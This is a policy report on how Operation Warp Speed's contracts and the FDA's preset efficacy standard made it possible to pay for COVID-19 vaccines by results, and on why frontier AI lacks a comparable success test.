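# Success criteria in Operation Warp Speed and their absence in frontier AI

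## What was Operation Warp Speed, and what is a success criterion?

Operation Warp Speed (OWS) was a United States government program that paid private companies to develop, test and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. It began in the spring of 2020, and Americans received the first of its vaccines that December. A new vaccine generally takes ten years or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). OWS was a crash program, a publicly funded effort that accepts higher cost and waste to reach a technical goal much faster than usual. Two weeks before the White House announced OWS, Jacobs and Armstrong (2020), in *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine*, likened it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Others have since proposed copying OWS for other goals,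 including desalination and artificial intelligence.

One explanation of Operation Warp Speed's success is that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that licenses medicines in the United States, had defined a successful vaccine in advance. The government could then pay for vaccines that met the definition and leave their design to the companies. If that is right, speeding up AI the same way would be hard, because there is no agreed definition of a successful AI system.

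### The program

The White House announced OWS on May 15, 2020 (Defense Department, *Operation Warp Speed*). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense (DOD) ran it together under a June 2020 memorandum. They renamed the partnership in April 2021 and dissolved it on December 31, 2021, according to *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Within HHS, the main participants were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which funds medicines for emergencies. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive at GlaxoSmithKline, guided the choice of vaccines, and General Gustave Perna was chief operating officer.

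Official descriptions differ on whether the FDA belonged to the program. HHS's June 2020 fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, lists the FDA as a partner, but the December version, *Fact Sheet*, does not. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn told a House committee that the agency would stay at arm's length from OWS and judge each vaccine on science and data alone, according to FDAnews' *Hahn Vows Regulatory Independence From Operation Warp Speed*.

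The usual figure for the cost of Operation Warp Speed is $18 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Inside Operation Warp Speed’s $18 Billion Sprint for a Vaccine* gave that as the upper end of the budget in October 2020, when the program had awarded a little over $12 billion in vaccine-related contracts. The government kept buying doses, and GAO found that the two departments had legally committed at least $29.8 billion by September 30, 2021. The $18 billion figure is therefore fair for the program as officials planned it in 2020, but too low for everything the partnership eventually bought.

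In June 2020, HHS said the goal was to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. In December, it described the goal as 300 million doses "with the initial doses available by January 2021", which is much easier to achieve. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), so the program fell far short of the June goal but met the December deadline for first doses. GAO says the program had the easier goal from its launch in May, so the June statement may have been loosely worded.

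Officials narrowed more than 100 vaccines in development to fourteen, then to six, two for each of three technologies. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make a coronavirus protein, which the immune system learns to attack. Viral vector vaccines use a different, altered virus to carry the coronavirus's genetic material into the body. Protein vaccines contain the viral protein itself and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The contract values below come from the Congressional Research Service's list of March 1, 2021. The last column gives the date of each vaccine's first emergency use authorization (EUA), as recorded by GAO in January 2022. An EUA is the FDA's permission to use an unlicensed product during a declared emergency.

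| Company | Technology | Contracts | Doses ordered | First EUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $5.97 billion | 300 million | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $4.94 billion, plus $954 million for development | 300 million | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Viral vector | $1 billion, plus $456 million for development | 100 million | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | 300 million | None by January 2022 |
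| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 100 million | None by January 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.04 billion, plus $30.8 million for development | 100 million | None by January 2022 |

Spreading the vaccine candidates across technologies was meant to raise the chance that at least one would work. D'Souza and Snyder illustrate this in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* with estimates for vaccines in development in 2020. The four most likely to work each had a 29 percent chance. If their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.29)⁴, or about 75 percent. But three of the four used the same technology, so a single flaw could make all three fail, which lowered the chance to 63 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 22 percent chance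 on its own.

So the government did choose among designs, by picking companies and technologies. It mostly left the firms to develop the vaccines. One large exception was Moderna's, which NIH scientists had developed jointly with the company. The government also paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running. HHS said this "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". The government might pay for doses that nobody could use, but the public would not receive a vaccine that had skipped its trials.

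### Goal, specification and test

Writers on OWS often credit it with a clear goal. In *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, Robertson and Wu (2023) argue that repeating its success requires agreement on "an urgent and specific goal", and their example is the 300 million doses. General Perna (2021) described a much larger goal in Senate testimony, calling OWS a collaboration "aimed at defeating the COVID-19 pandemic". These are different kinds of statement, and an official could not have used either to decide whether to pay for a particular vaccine.

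A goal is the outcome a program is meant to bring about, here the end of the pandemic. A specification describes the product to be made, here a certain quantity of a vaccine against this virus. A test is a measurement that determines whether a given product qualifies. A success criterion is a test that someone states before the work starts.

One of the three can be met without the others, as happened in 2020 and 2021. Merck and its partner IAVI had a vaccine candidate, with $38 million of federal support from outside OWS, that fitted the specification as well as any other. They abandoned it in January 2021 because, the Congressional Research Service notes, it had not shown sufficient efficacy. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines passed their test easily, with an efficacy of about 95 percent, which means that vaccinated people in the trials fell ill at about a twentieth of the rate of those who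 received a placebo. By September 2021 the government had acquired enough vaccine for 373 million people. Yet in January 2022 GAO reported more than 830,000 American deaths and a sharp rise in cases from the Omicron variant. The pandemic had not ended, but this gave the government no grounds for refusing to pay Pfizer. Pfizer had agreed to supply a vaccine that the FDA would authorize, which was within its power, unlike ending the pandemic.

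The FDA set the test in guidance of June 2020, which FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) reprints in an appendix. The guidance uses the phrase "statistical success criterion" and sets a minimum efficacy of 50 percent, with an allowance for chance. The same requirements applied to every vaccine, whatever its technology. The government made its first awards to vaccine companies in March and April 2020, before the guidance existed, so some companies started work without knowing the standard. But the companies knew it before they ran the large trials that would decide whether their vaccines met it, the first of which began on July 27. Federal officials also oversaw the trial protocols, which companies had decided for themselves in earlier public-private partnerships.

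### Paying for work and paying for results

D'Souza and Snyder distinguish two ways governments can pay for innovation. Push funding covers work and costs whether or not the work succeeds, while pull funding is paid only if a stated result is achieved.

A homeowner whose cellar floods can pay a builder by the day to work on the problem, which is push funding, or promise a sum if the cellar stays dry until spring, which is pull funding. The promise is only worth making if both sides know what "dry" means and can check it, for example "no standing water on the floor after any rainfall before April." That is a functional specification, which states what the work must achieve and leaves the method open. A design specification also fixes the method, such as a drain one meter deep along the north wall with a certain make of pump. A functional specification leaves the builder free to use a better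 idea and bear the loss if it fails. With a design specification, the owner has to know how to drain a cellar, and still owes the money if the builder follows the drawing exactly and the water comes in anyway.

Pull funding, which pays only firms that succeed, can cost far more than push funding, which covers firms' costs up front. D'Souza and Snyder imagine five firms that each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine, with chances of success of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Covering all their costs takes $5 billion. A prize must be $10 billion to attract the weakest firm, which has a one in ten chance of success, and every firm that succeeds collects the same amount. On average 1.5 firms succeed, so the expected cost is $15 billion. Paying 85 percent of the costs up front and adding a smaller prize for success lowers the expected cost to $6.5 billion and still leaves each firm with some of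 its own money at risk.

OWS combined push and pull funding. Pfizer was the purest case of pull funding, since it paid for its own trials and production and would recover money from the program only by selling authorized doses. D'Souza and Snyder find push funding in the deals with all the other companies. The Congressional Research Service, which counts only money for development, finds it at three of the six companies. By either count, OWS paid many of the companies' costs along the way, in addition to promising to buy results.

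D'Souza and Snyder argue that the promise was possible because the government could write a target product profile, a list of the properties that a future product must have. Officials knew that they wanted a vaccine and which virus it was for, and they could take the required safety and efficacy from the FDA's standards. The economists doubt that anyone could have written such a list much in advance for the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, and they conclude that pull funding would have been impractical for both. Both programs still succeeded, so not every crash program needs a test to succeed, though pull funding may require one.

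### The argument about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, summarize a contract and help to plan an experiment. A small number of private companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build these models. The US government does not direct their research as it directed the work on the atomic bomb, though some people want it to do more. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye concedes that advanced AI is hard to define and asks the government to supply the definitions, benchmarks and tests.

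That request makes the comparison with vaccines difficult. Robertson and Wu warn that the OWS approach is unlikely to work for aims that are too broad, such as curing cancer, which is many diseases with separate research problems. "Better AI" is arguably broader still. The argument for this difficulty has four steps, each open to dispute.

1. *OWS could pay for results because a test existed.* This depends on what the FDA required and on how the contracts used it, the subjects of "What counted as a successful COVID-19 vaccine, and who decided?" and "How can a contract pay for something that does not exist yet?" The test may also get too much of the credit, since OWS had a great deal of money and decades of earlier research behind it. See "How much did the preset standard contribute to the vaccine program's success?" and, for programs that managed without one, "Have other crash programs succeeded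 without a clear test?"

2. *Frontier AI has no such test.* A test could measure whether a model has reached some wanted level of ability, or whether it is safe enough and stays below some limit. "Is there an agreed target for frontier AI?" takes the first possibility, and "Is there a safety standard or capability limit that a contract could cite?" the second.

3. *So a contract to speed up frontier AI must either pay for effort or have the state write the test.* There may be ways around this, such as paying for narrower products that do have tests, or borrowing a test from someone outside government. Past practice is the best evidence on how far they go. See "What has the US government paid for in AI, and how did it define success?"

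4. *Writing the test may amount to choosing what is built.* The vaccine case seems at first to refute this, because the FDA is part of the state and its test left companies free to use any technology they liked. But everyone already agreed on what a vaccine was for. The homeowner with the wet cellar can leave the method to the builder for the same reason. An owner who only wants the house "improved" has to pay by the day or decide what would count as an improvement, and whoever decides that has chosen between a new kitchen and a new roof. Whether a test for a general-purpose model can avoid making that kind of choice is the subject of "Can the state set a test without deciding what gets built?"

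## What counted as a successful COVID-19 vaccine, and who decided?

American law requires a licensed vaccine to be "safe, pure, and potent" but gives no figure for any of these. The standard for emergency use is lower. The FDA must find that a product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. In the spring of 2020, a company could not have worked out from these laws how well its vaccine had to perform.

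The FDA supplied numbers on June 30, 2020. This was unusual. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center that regulates vaccines, said a week later that the agency does not typically set efficacy targets in vaccine guidance, according to Mezher (2020), in *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*. The numbers were recommendations, and companies could propose another approach that satisfied the law. Nor did reaching them guarantee approval, because the FDA would also examine safety and manufacturing. Companies knew what evidence the agency wanted, but the agency kept the decision. (For how contracts used that decision, see "How can a contract pay for something that does not exist yet?")

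### The June 2020 standard

The FDA wanted companies to count how many trial participants became sick with COVID-19. Measuring antibodies would have been quicker, but scientists did not yet know which immune responses protected against the disease, so the agency would not accept antibody levels as a substitute. It asked for large trials that randomly assigned participants to receive the vaccine or a placebo, with neither participants nor researchers knowing who had received which.

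A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures to judge a product. The FDA let companies choose as their main endpoint either COVID-19 or infection with the virus, whether or not it caused symptoms. It also recommended a standard definition of a COVID-19 case, which companies could use for their main analysis or a secondary one. A case was a person with a positive laboratory test and at least one of eleven symptoms or groups of symptoms, from difficulty breathing to a runny nose.

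The estimated efficacy then had to be at least 50 percent, and the lower end of the confidence interval around it had to be above 30 percent. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that accounts for chance. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the vaccine's true efficacy. Trials with few cases produce wide intervals. Companies that checked their results early had to meet the same two conditions, with the interval adjusted because each extra check gives a vaccine another chance to pass by luck.

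The FDA asked for at least as much safety evidence as it did for other preventive vaccines. It asked companies to record common reactions for at least seven days after each dose, other health problems for at least three to four weeks, and serious problems for at least six months after the last dose. The usual minimum for a license was 3,000 vaccinated people, which trials of this size would easily exceed.

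The FDA was especially worried that a vaccine might make the disease worse. An early vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common childhood infection, had made that disease worse in infants in the 1960s, and some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had led to similar lung damage in animals. The FDA therefore asked companies to compare severe cases in the two groups during the trial and to decide in advance what would make them stop it.

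### Why 50 percent?

The figure was a judgment about what the agency could tolerate. "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No," Marks said. He argued that if the bar were much lower, a passing vaccine might turn out to have very little effect, but if it were 70 or 80 percent, the virus might spread through the population before any vaccine passed. Marks also thought that eradicating the virus would probably take a vaccine about 70 percent effective, given to at least 70 percent of people. A vaccine could therefore pass the FDA's test and still be too weak to eradicate the virus.

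A weak vaccine could also do harm. Fink (2020) listed three ways in *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, a presentation to the FDA's outside advisers. Vaccinated people might feel safe and stop taking precautions, and the vaccine's wide use might interfere with the testing of better ones. Later vaccines might also qualify by comparison with the weak one, a problem known as bio-creep.

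Bio-creep, a decline in efficacy across successive vaccines, follows from a rule for companies that could no longer ethically give anyone a placebo. They could compare a new vaccine with a proven one, and had to show that it allowed no more than 10 percent more disease. If the proven vaccine has an efficacy of 50 percent, vaccinated people fall ill at 0.50 times the normal rate. A successor that allows 10 percent more disease raises this to 0.55 times the normal rate, an efficacy of 45 percent. If each later company compares its vaccine with the one before, efficacy could fall to about 40 percent and then 33 percent, even though every vaccine passed its own comparison. A higher initial efficacy requirement leaves more room for this decline.

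Fink also noted that a lax standard becomes riskier as more vaccines enter trials. A vaccine whose true efficacy is 30 percent has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing the confidence-interval condition. With six such vaccines in separate trials, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.975⁶, or about 14 percent.

### How to calculate a pass

Vaccine efficacy (VE) is 1 minus the rate of disease among vaccinated people divided by the rate among people who received the placebo. If the two groups are the same size and researchers follow them for equally long, the case counts can stand in for the rates:

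VE = 1 − (vaccine cases ÷ placebo cases)

For every case in the placebo group, there are then 1 − VE cases in the vaccine group, and 2 − VE cases in total. So the vaccine group's share of all cases is:

(1 − VE) ÷ (2 − VE)

Pfizer planned to run its final analysis once its trial had recorded 164 cases (Oloo, 2020, *A Comparison of Vaccine Efficacy Elements in Advanced Stage Clinical Trial Protocols*). The formula for vaccine efficacy gives the expected split of those cases between the vaccine and placebo groups at different levels of efficacy.

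| Vaccine efficacy | Vaccine group's share of cases | Expected vaccine cases out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 82 |
| 30% | 41.2% | 67.5 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 54.7 |
| 60% | 28.6% | 46.9 |
| 95% | 4.8% | 7.8 |

The estimated efficacy would reach 50 percent only if the vaccine group had no more than a third of the cases. A split of 54 cases in the vaccine group to 110 in the placebo group would just pass, with an estimate of 50.9 percent. Moving one case to the vaccine group, for a split of 55 to 109, would lower the estimate to 49.5 percent, which fails. The 54-to-110 split also meets the second condition, since the lower end of an ordinary 95 percent interval is roughly 32 percent. Pfizer's own statistical method allowed for an early look at the data, which could lower the cutoff by a case or so.

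With fewer cases, the second condition is harder to meet than the first. Pfizer did its first early analysis at 94 cases. If 31 of those had been in the vaccine group and 63 in the placebo group, the estimate would again be about 51 percent, but the lower end of the interval would be only about 25 percent, so the vaccine would fail. Companies could analyze their results early, but a vaccine then needed a higher efficacy estimate to pass.

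Pfizer had planned for an efficacy of 60 percent. At that level, 164 cases would give the trial a 90 percent chance of showing that true efficacy was above 30 percent. The final analysis counted 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. If the vaccine group had had 56 of the 170 cases, seven times as many as it did, the estimate would still have been above 50 percent. The lower end of an ordinary 95 percent interval is about 90 percent, far above 30 percent.

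These trials ran until a set number of COVID-19 cases had occurred, so their length depended on how fast the virus spread. Pfizer assumed that about 1.3 percent of the placebo group would fall ill in a year, so it needed almost 44,000 participants to get enough cases.

### Making the trials comparable

The FDA's conditions applied to every company, but each company wrote its own definition of a case for its main analysis. Oloo compared the plans for the four large trials that included American participants in 2020.

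| Company | Participants (vaccine to placebo) | What counted as a case, besides a positive test | When counting began | Cases planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 30,000 (1:1) | Cough, breathlessness or pneumonia, or any two milder symptoms from a list | 14 days after dose 2 | 151 |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 43,998 (1:1) | Any one symptom from a list | 7 days after dose 2 | 164 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 60,000 (1:1) | Moderate to severe disease | 14 days after the single dose | 154 |
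| AstraZeneca/Oxford | 30,000 (2:1) | Breathlessness, low oxygen or pneumonia, or any two milder symptoms from a list | 14 days after dose 2 | 150 |

These differences affected who counted as a case. A participant with a positive test and only a sore throat was a case in Pfizer's main analysis but not in Moderna's. Johnson & Johnson's definition of moderate disease included any two of a list of symptoms, so a cough and a headache were enough, even though its standard looks much stricter than the others. AstraZeneca vaccinated two people for every one who received a placebo, so 50 percent efficacy in its trial would mean that half the cases were in the vaccine group, rather than the one third expected with groups of equal size.

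To make their results easier to compare, all four companies also agreed to analyze them using the FDA's eleven-symptom definition. A participant who tested positive and whose only symptom was a headache would have counted as a case in all four of these secondary analyses but in none of the main ones. The companies also used the FDA's definition of severe disease and included an analysis that started 14 days after the last dose. The FDA cautioned that differences in trial design or participants could still distort comparisons.

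Follow-up of sick participants was similar too. Larry Corey, a leader of the government's network of COVID-19 trial sites, described it in *Why the Operation Warp Speed Vaccine Studies Aren’t Limited to Severe Disease* (2020). Participants with COVID-19 answered a standard questionnaire about their symptoms every day, and researchers took samples every two to four days to see how long the participants shed the virus.

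The FDA also recommended that an independent board monitor each trial's safety. NIH appointed one board for all the government-funded trials. Unlike the companies and investigators, its members could see which participants had received the vaccine, so they could look for harm without revealing the results to anyone with a stake in them. They could recommend pausing or stopping a trial. If they saw a warning sign in one trial, they would know to look for it in the others. Pfizer, which paid for its own trial, had a separate board.

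### The two-month rule

The June guidance was mostly about licenses, for which the FDA wanted at least six months of data on serious side effects. By late summer, the first vaccines were likely to reach the public sooner, under an EUA. The FDA had promised only to judge EUA requests case by case.

The FDA's recent record with EUAs was poor. It had authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump favored, for COVID-19 patients despite a lack of evidence, and later reversed the decision. In August its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly exaggerated the benefits of blood plasma from recovered patients at a news conference with the president. Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues (2020) report in *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* that drug companies and medical groups were privately asking the FDA what a vaccine would need for an EUA.

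In early September, a small team in the FDA's vaccine office wrote that a vaccine would have to meet the same 50 and 30 percent conditions as for a license. Companies would also need to follow at least half of participants for at least two months after their last dose. They would need well over 3,000 vaccinated people with at least one month of follow-up, and enough severe cases in the placebo group, generally five or more, to check that the vaccine was not making the disease worse.

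Fink explained that two months would leave time to notice and investigate the uncommon but serious reactions that vaccines can plausibly cause, which generally begin within six weeks. The delay would also show whether protection lasted beyond the body's first, general response to the injection.

The two-month follow-up requirement also had a political effect. Trump had repeatedly promised a vaccine before the election on November 3. Moderna's trial began on July 27, with four weeks between doses, so even its first volunteers would not reach two months after their second dose until about October 24. The trial could not get half of its 30,000 participants to that point by Election Day.

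On September 23 Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, told Hahn that the White House would not approve the guidance, according to two officials who spoke anonymously to Kaplan and colleagues. A senior official said there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the extra requirement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House nixes tougher FDA guidelines on vaccine approval* (2020). FDA scientists got around the refusal by including a condensed version of the guidance in the briefing papers for an October 22 meeting of the agency's outside advisers. It was in an appendix, under the heading of advice already given to companies. The FDA normally publishes such papers a few days before a meeting, but it posted these on October 6. The White House had about an hour's notice and cleared the full guidance later that day.

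Another official told Kaplan and colleagues that Meadows had worried only that new guidance in the middle of the trials might confuse companies. The worry was reasonable in principle, since a requirement published in October, after trials had begun in July, is not strictly a success criterion. But the new rule did not change how anyone counted cases, and a company could satisfy it by waiting. The companies also did not seem confused. Johnson & Johnson and Merck called for the guidance to be released, and the biotechnology industry's trade group asked for the same in a public letter. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, later investigated and concluded that the White House had blocked the guidance because of its effect on timing. The delay lasted more than three weeks (Local 10, 2022).

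This independence was weaker than it may appear. The FDA is part of HHS, one of the two departments buying the vaccines, and Hahn reported to the health secretary, Alex Azar. The White House could delay the agency's guidance, and the president could have fired its commissioner. The standard survived because career scientists were willing to publish it, Hahn backed them, and the companies had their own reasons to want it. Many Americans already distrusted a vaccine they suspected was being rushed. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, told Kaplan and colleagues that few people in industry would want to appear to be following the president's timetable.

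The White House wanted a success by a certain date, so it had reason to accept a vaccine too early. Buyers are usually kept separate from judges for the opposite reason, that they might reject good work to avoid paying. A written standard made it harder to accept a vaccine early without attracting notice. The FDA had only the loose legal test to apply to hydroxychloroquine, but anyone who authorized a vaccine in October would have had to abandon a published rule.

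### What the trials did not measure

At the same October meeting, Peter Doshi, a pharmacy researcher and an editor at the medical journal BMJ, told the advisers that the trials were measuring the wrong thing. His main complaint in *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (Doshi, 2020) was that a person with a positive test and a cough could count as a case. The trials could show that a vaccine prevented such illness, but their designs could not give firm answers on whether it prevented hospital admissions, deaths or the spread of the virus, or how well it protected old and frail people. Doshi thought even the FDA's definition of severe disease was too loose. A blood-oxygen reading of 93 percent or below qualified, yet about one in twenty healthy people aged 65 or over have readings of 92 percent or below. He wanted the FDA to tighten its criteria while the trials were still running.

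Corey's main reply was that waiting for enough severe cases to judge a vaccine would have added 18 months. The trials were expected to produce about 150 cases each, and few would be severe, because the volunteers were generally healthy, alert to symptoms and able to get tested at once. Corey also pointed to other diseases, where vaccines that prevent mild illness almost always prevent severe illness too, often somewhat better.

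Even if a vaccine worked well against severe disease, a trial could have too few severe cases to show it. Suppose that 8 of a trial's 150 cases were severe. All 8 would have to be in the placebo group to put the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for efficacy above 30 percent. If the vaccine truly prevented 80 percent of severe cases, each one would have a five in six chance of being in the placebo group. The chance that all 8 were would be only about 23 percent, so the vaccine would probably fail.

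Corey had a strong case for using milder disease as the main endpoint in a pandemic, though the claim that protection would extend to severe disease was an inference from other vaccines. The inference was reasonable, and the companies also collected data on severity as a secondary measure. Corey's answer on transmission was much weaker. Three of the four companies planned to look for infections without symptoms, but counting infections would not show how much vaccinated people who still got infected spread the virus.

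The FDA knew its test of success was incomplete. Fink told the advisers that when a trial succeeded, there might still be little evidence on how long protection lasted or how well the vaccine prevented the most severe disease. The agency therefore wanted companies to keep their placebo groups going after an EUA, and did not consider an EUA alone a reason to offer those participants the vaccine.

Doshi and the FDA disagreed about whether passing the trial was enough to justify giving a vaccine to millions of people. They did not dispute how to tell whether a vaccine had passed, which anyone with the case counts could check, so a more precise definition of a case could not have settled the disagreement. The FDA and the companies had to weigh learning more against getting results sooner when they chose the endpoint, and they made that choice on the public's behalf.

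### The end of the fixed figure

The 50 percent bar lasted until October 2023, when FDA removed both the 50 and the 30 percent figures in *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2023). The agency instead asked each company to choose its own figures and show that they were "appropriately justified". The law firm Foley Hoag found in *FDA Releases First New COVID-19 Vaccine BLA Guidance Since 2020* (2023) that much of the rest of the guidance stayed the same.

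The FDA gave only a short reason for the change, "the available data on vaccine effectiveness". It also noted that only very young children were still likely to have no antibodies from vaccination or infection. Such widespread immunity probably matters because a placebo trial in 2020 compared vaccinated people with people who mostly had no immunity, while one in 2023 would usually compare people with some immunity to people with a little more. There was no reason why 50 percent should be the right difference to require in the later comparison. The agency withdrew its EUA guidance at the same time, since the public health emergency had ended in May, and said it preferred to communicate directly with individual manufacturers.

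In May 2025, new leaders at the FDA again changed what evidence they wanted. Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, the new head of the center that Marks had run, argued that the agency's pandemic decisions had lacked "gold-standard evidence" and that it had lost the public's trust as a result, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They proposed limiting the yearly vaccines for people under 65 to those at high risk, and asking for new placebo-controlled trials. The eligibility limits were still in place when the FDA approved the 2026 vaccines that August, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA approves new COVID shots* (2026).

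## How can a contract pay for something that does not exist yet?

On July 21, 2020, Pfizer agreed to sell the US government 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine it had not yet chosen. It was testing several candidates with its German partner BioNTech and expected to pick one that month. The FDA had published its standard three weeks earlier, so the two sides could agree on what the vaccine had to achieve before either knew which candidate it would be.

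HHS later released many of the OWS contracts with some dates and amounts blacked out. Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca each agreed to supply a first 100 million doses, but their contracts differed greatly in how much of the payment depended on the FDA's decision.

### Pfizer: payment on authorization

The Army handled the purchase for HHS. U.S. Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020) sets out Pfizer's terms. Success meant making 100 million doses and delivering them once the FDA had approved or authorized the vaccine. The government would pay $19.50 for each dose it received, or $1.95 billion in all. It would pay nothing for research, trials or the development of the manufacturing process.

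The contract defines the criteria for authorization loosely, by citing the FDA's 2017 general guidance on emergency use authorizations and its June 2020 vaccine guidance, which was mostly about licenses. This did little harm because Pfizer's payment depended on the FDA's decision, not on a figure in the contract. When the FDA asked in October for two months of follow-up, nobody had to renegotiate what counted as success. Pfizer and BioNTech had hoped to have an authorized vaccine by October 31, and the contract provided for talks about a new delivery schedule if the FDA took longer. The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11.

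If the vaccine failed, the government would owe Pfizer nothing. The contract describes the company's efforts as "aspirational in nature" and frees it from liability for failing to win authorization.

Pfizer carried the risk and kept control of the work. It owned its data and inventions, wrote most of its reports in its own format, and did not have to open its financial records to auditors until the government had made a payment. The government could not order it to stop work unless a law or court required it. One table in the contract lists "success criteria" for each stage of development. The criterion for choosing the vaccine was that a joint committee of Pfizer and BioNTech endorsed the choice.

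Legally, all this was a prototype project. The Army used an other transaction agreement, a flexible contract that is exempt from most procurement rules and that agencies often use for prototypes. Pfizer had to demonstrate that it could make and distribute a new vaccine on a huge scale during a pandemic. If it succeeded, the government could order up to 500 million more doses without inviting other companies to compete.

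### Moderna: payment for doses, with a bonus

U.S. Army Contracting Command (2020) used an ordinary procurement contract for Moderna, which took effect on August 9. The price was $12.25 a dose, or $1.225 billion for 100 million doses. Moderna would get another $3 a dose, or $300 million, only if the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine by January 31, 2021. The FDA authorized it on December 18, six weeks before the deadline.

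The basic price did not depend on the FDA in the same way. Moderna would test each batch against its own specifications and send the government a certificate of the results. Officials would check the shipment for damage and count the doses, and they could ask the FDA whether a batch met Moderna's specifications. These checks would establish that Moderna had made the promised product, but not that it prevented COVID-19. The government would take ownership of the first 37 million doses, worth $453 million, at the factory.

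HHS blacked out the timing of acceptance, so that clause might contain some link to authorization. This is unlikely, because another clause let the government cancel the contract if Moderna's vaccine failed to win authorization. The government would hardly have needed that option if it already owed nothing for an unauthorized vaccine. Under the standard federal terms for such a cancellation, a company can generally recover the cost of the work it has done.

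Moderna could also receive $601.4 million before it delivered any doses, as it reached agreed milestones. The government would deduct this advance from later payments for doses, so it would not raise the total price. If the vaccine failed, the government could bear much of the loss.

### AstraZeneca: payment for work

In October, U.S. Army Contracting Command (2020) agreed to pay AstraZeneca $1.209 billion to run a trial with 30,000 participants and supply 100 million doses. It divided the money into 44 payments. The first was due when the company signed, and others when it produced records of test batches, submitted reports or recruited volunteers. Twenty were for successive groups of trial participants. AstraZeneca would earn one payment by applying for a license, whether or not the FDA granted it.

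The payment schedule has no milestone for authorization. Six of the payments were due when a government official accepted finished doses. Even if that official would accept only an authorized vaccine, the payments for signing, test batches and recruiting volunteers would not have depended on authorization.

The two sides started work before they had settled the final terms of the agreement. For a planned trial in children, they included a rough cost estimate and left the technical requirements for later negotiation.

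### How much depended on the FDA?

| | Pfizer | Moderna | AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | July 21, 2020 | August 9, 2020 | October 28, 2020 |
| Most the company could earn | $1.95 billion | $1.525 billion | $1.209 billion, including trials |
| Money before delivery | None | $601.4 million, as an advance | Payments for signing, test batches, trial enrollment and reports |
| Condition for payment on doses | FDA authorization and delivery | Moderna's own specifications and the right quantity | Acceptance by a government official |
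| Money openly tied to authorization | All of it | $300 million | None in the payment schedule |

D'Souza and Snyder write that every company in the program had a contract promising payment per dose once the FDA authorized its vaccine, but NPR reported that only Pfizer's payment depended on authorization. The contracts for these three companies are much closer to NPR's account, except for Moderna's bonus. But D'Souza and Snyder are right that all three had a buyer before they had a product.

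If all three vaccines had failed their trials in November 2020, Pfizer would have received nothing, Moderna could have asked the government to cover its costs, and AstraZeneca could have billed for each milestone it had reached. So the claim that OWS could pay for results because a test existed fits Pfizer very well but Moderna only in part. For AstraZeneca, the government was paying for the trial, and the FDA's standard mainly determined what the trial had to show.

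### Why paying only for success is expensive

OWS had a financial reason not to treat every company like Pfizer. In D'Souza and Snyder's example of five firms with costs of $1 billion each, a pure prize cost three times as much as covering the firms' costs. A firm breaks even if the prize is $1 billion divided by its chance of success. The prize must therefore be large enough to attract the firm least likely to succeed, and every other firm is offered the same amount.

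| Chance of success | Smallest prize that attracts the firm | Expected income from a $10 billion prize | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| 40% | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| 30% | $3.3 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | $5 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| **All five** | | **$15 billion** | **$10 billion** |

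The $10 billion of expected profit goes to the four stronger firms, which would have taken part for less. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the buyer pays it as a result of lacking information. If the buyer knew each firm's chances, it could offer each the prize in the second column. Its expected cost would then be $5 billion, the same as if it had covered the firms' costs. OWS could avoid some of this expense by bargaining with each company separately, though officials did not know the companies' true chances either.

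A mixture of push and pull reduces the rent. If the buyer covers a share *s* of each firm's costs and offers a prize just large enough to make up the rest, its expected cost in billions of dollars is:

5*s* + 15(1 − *s*)

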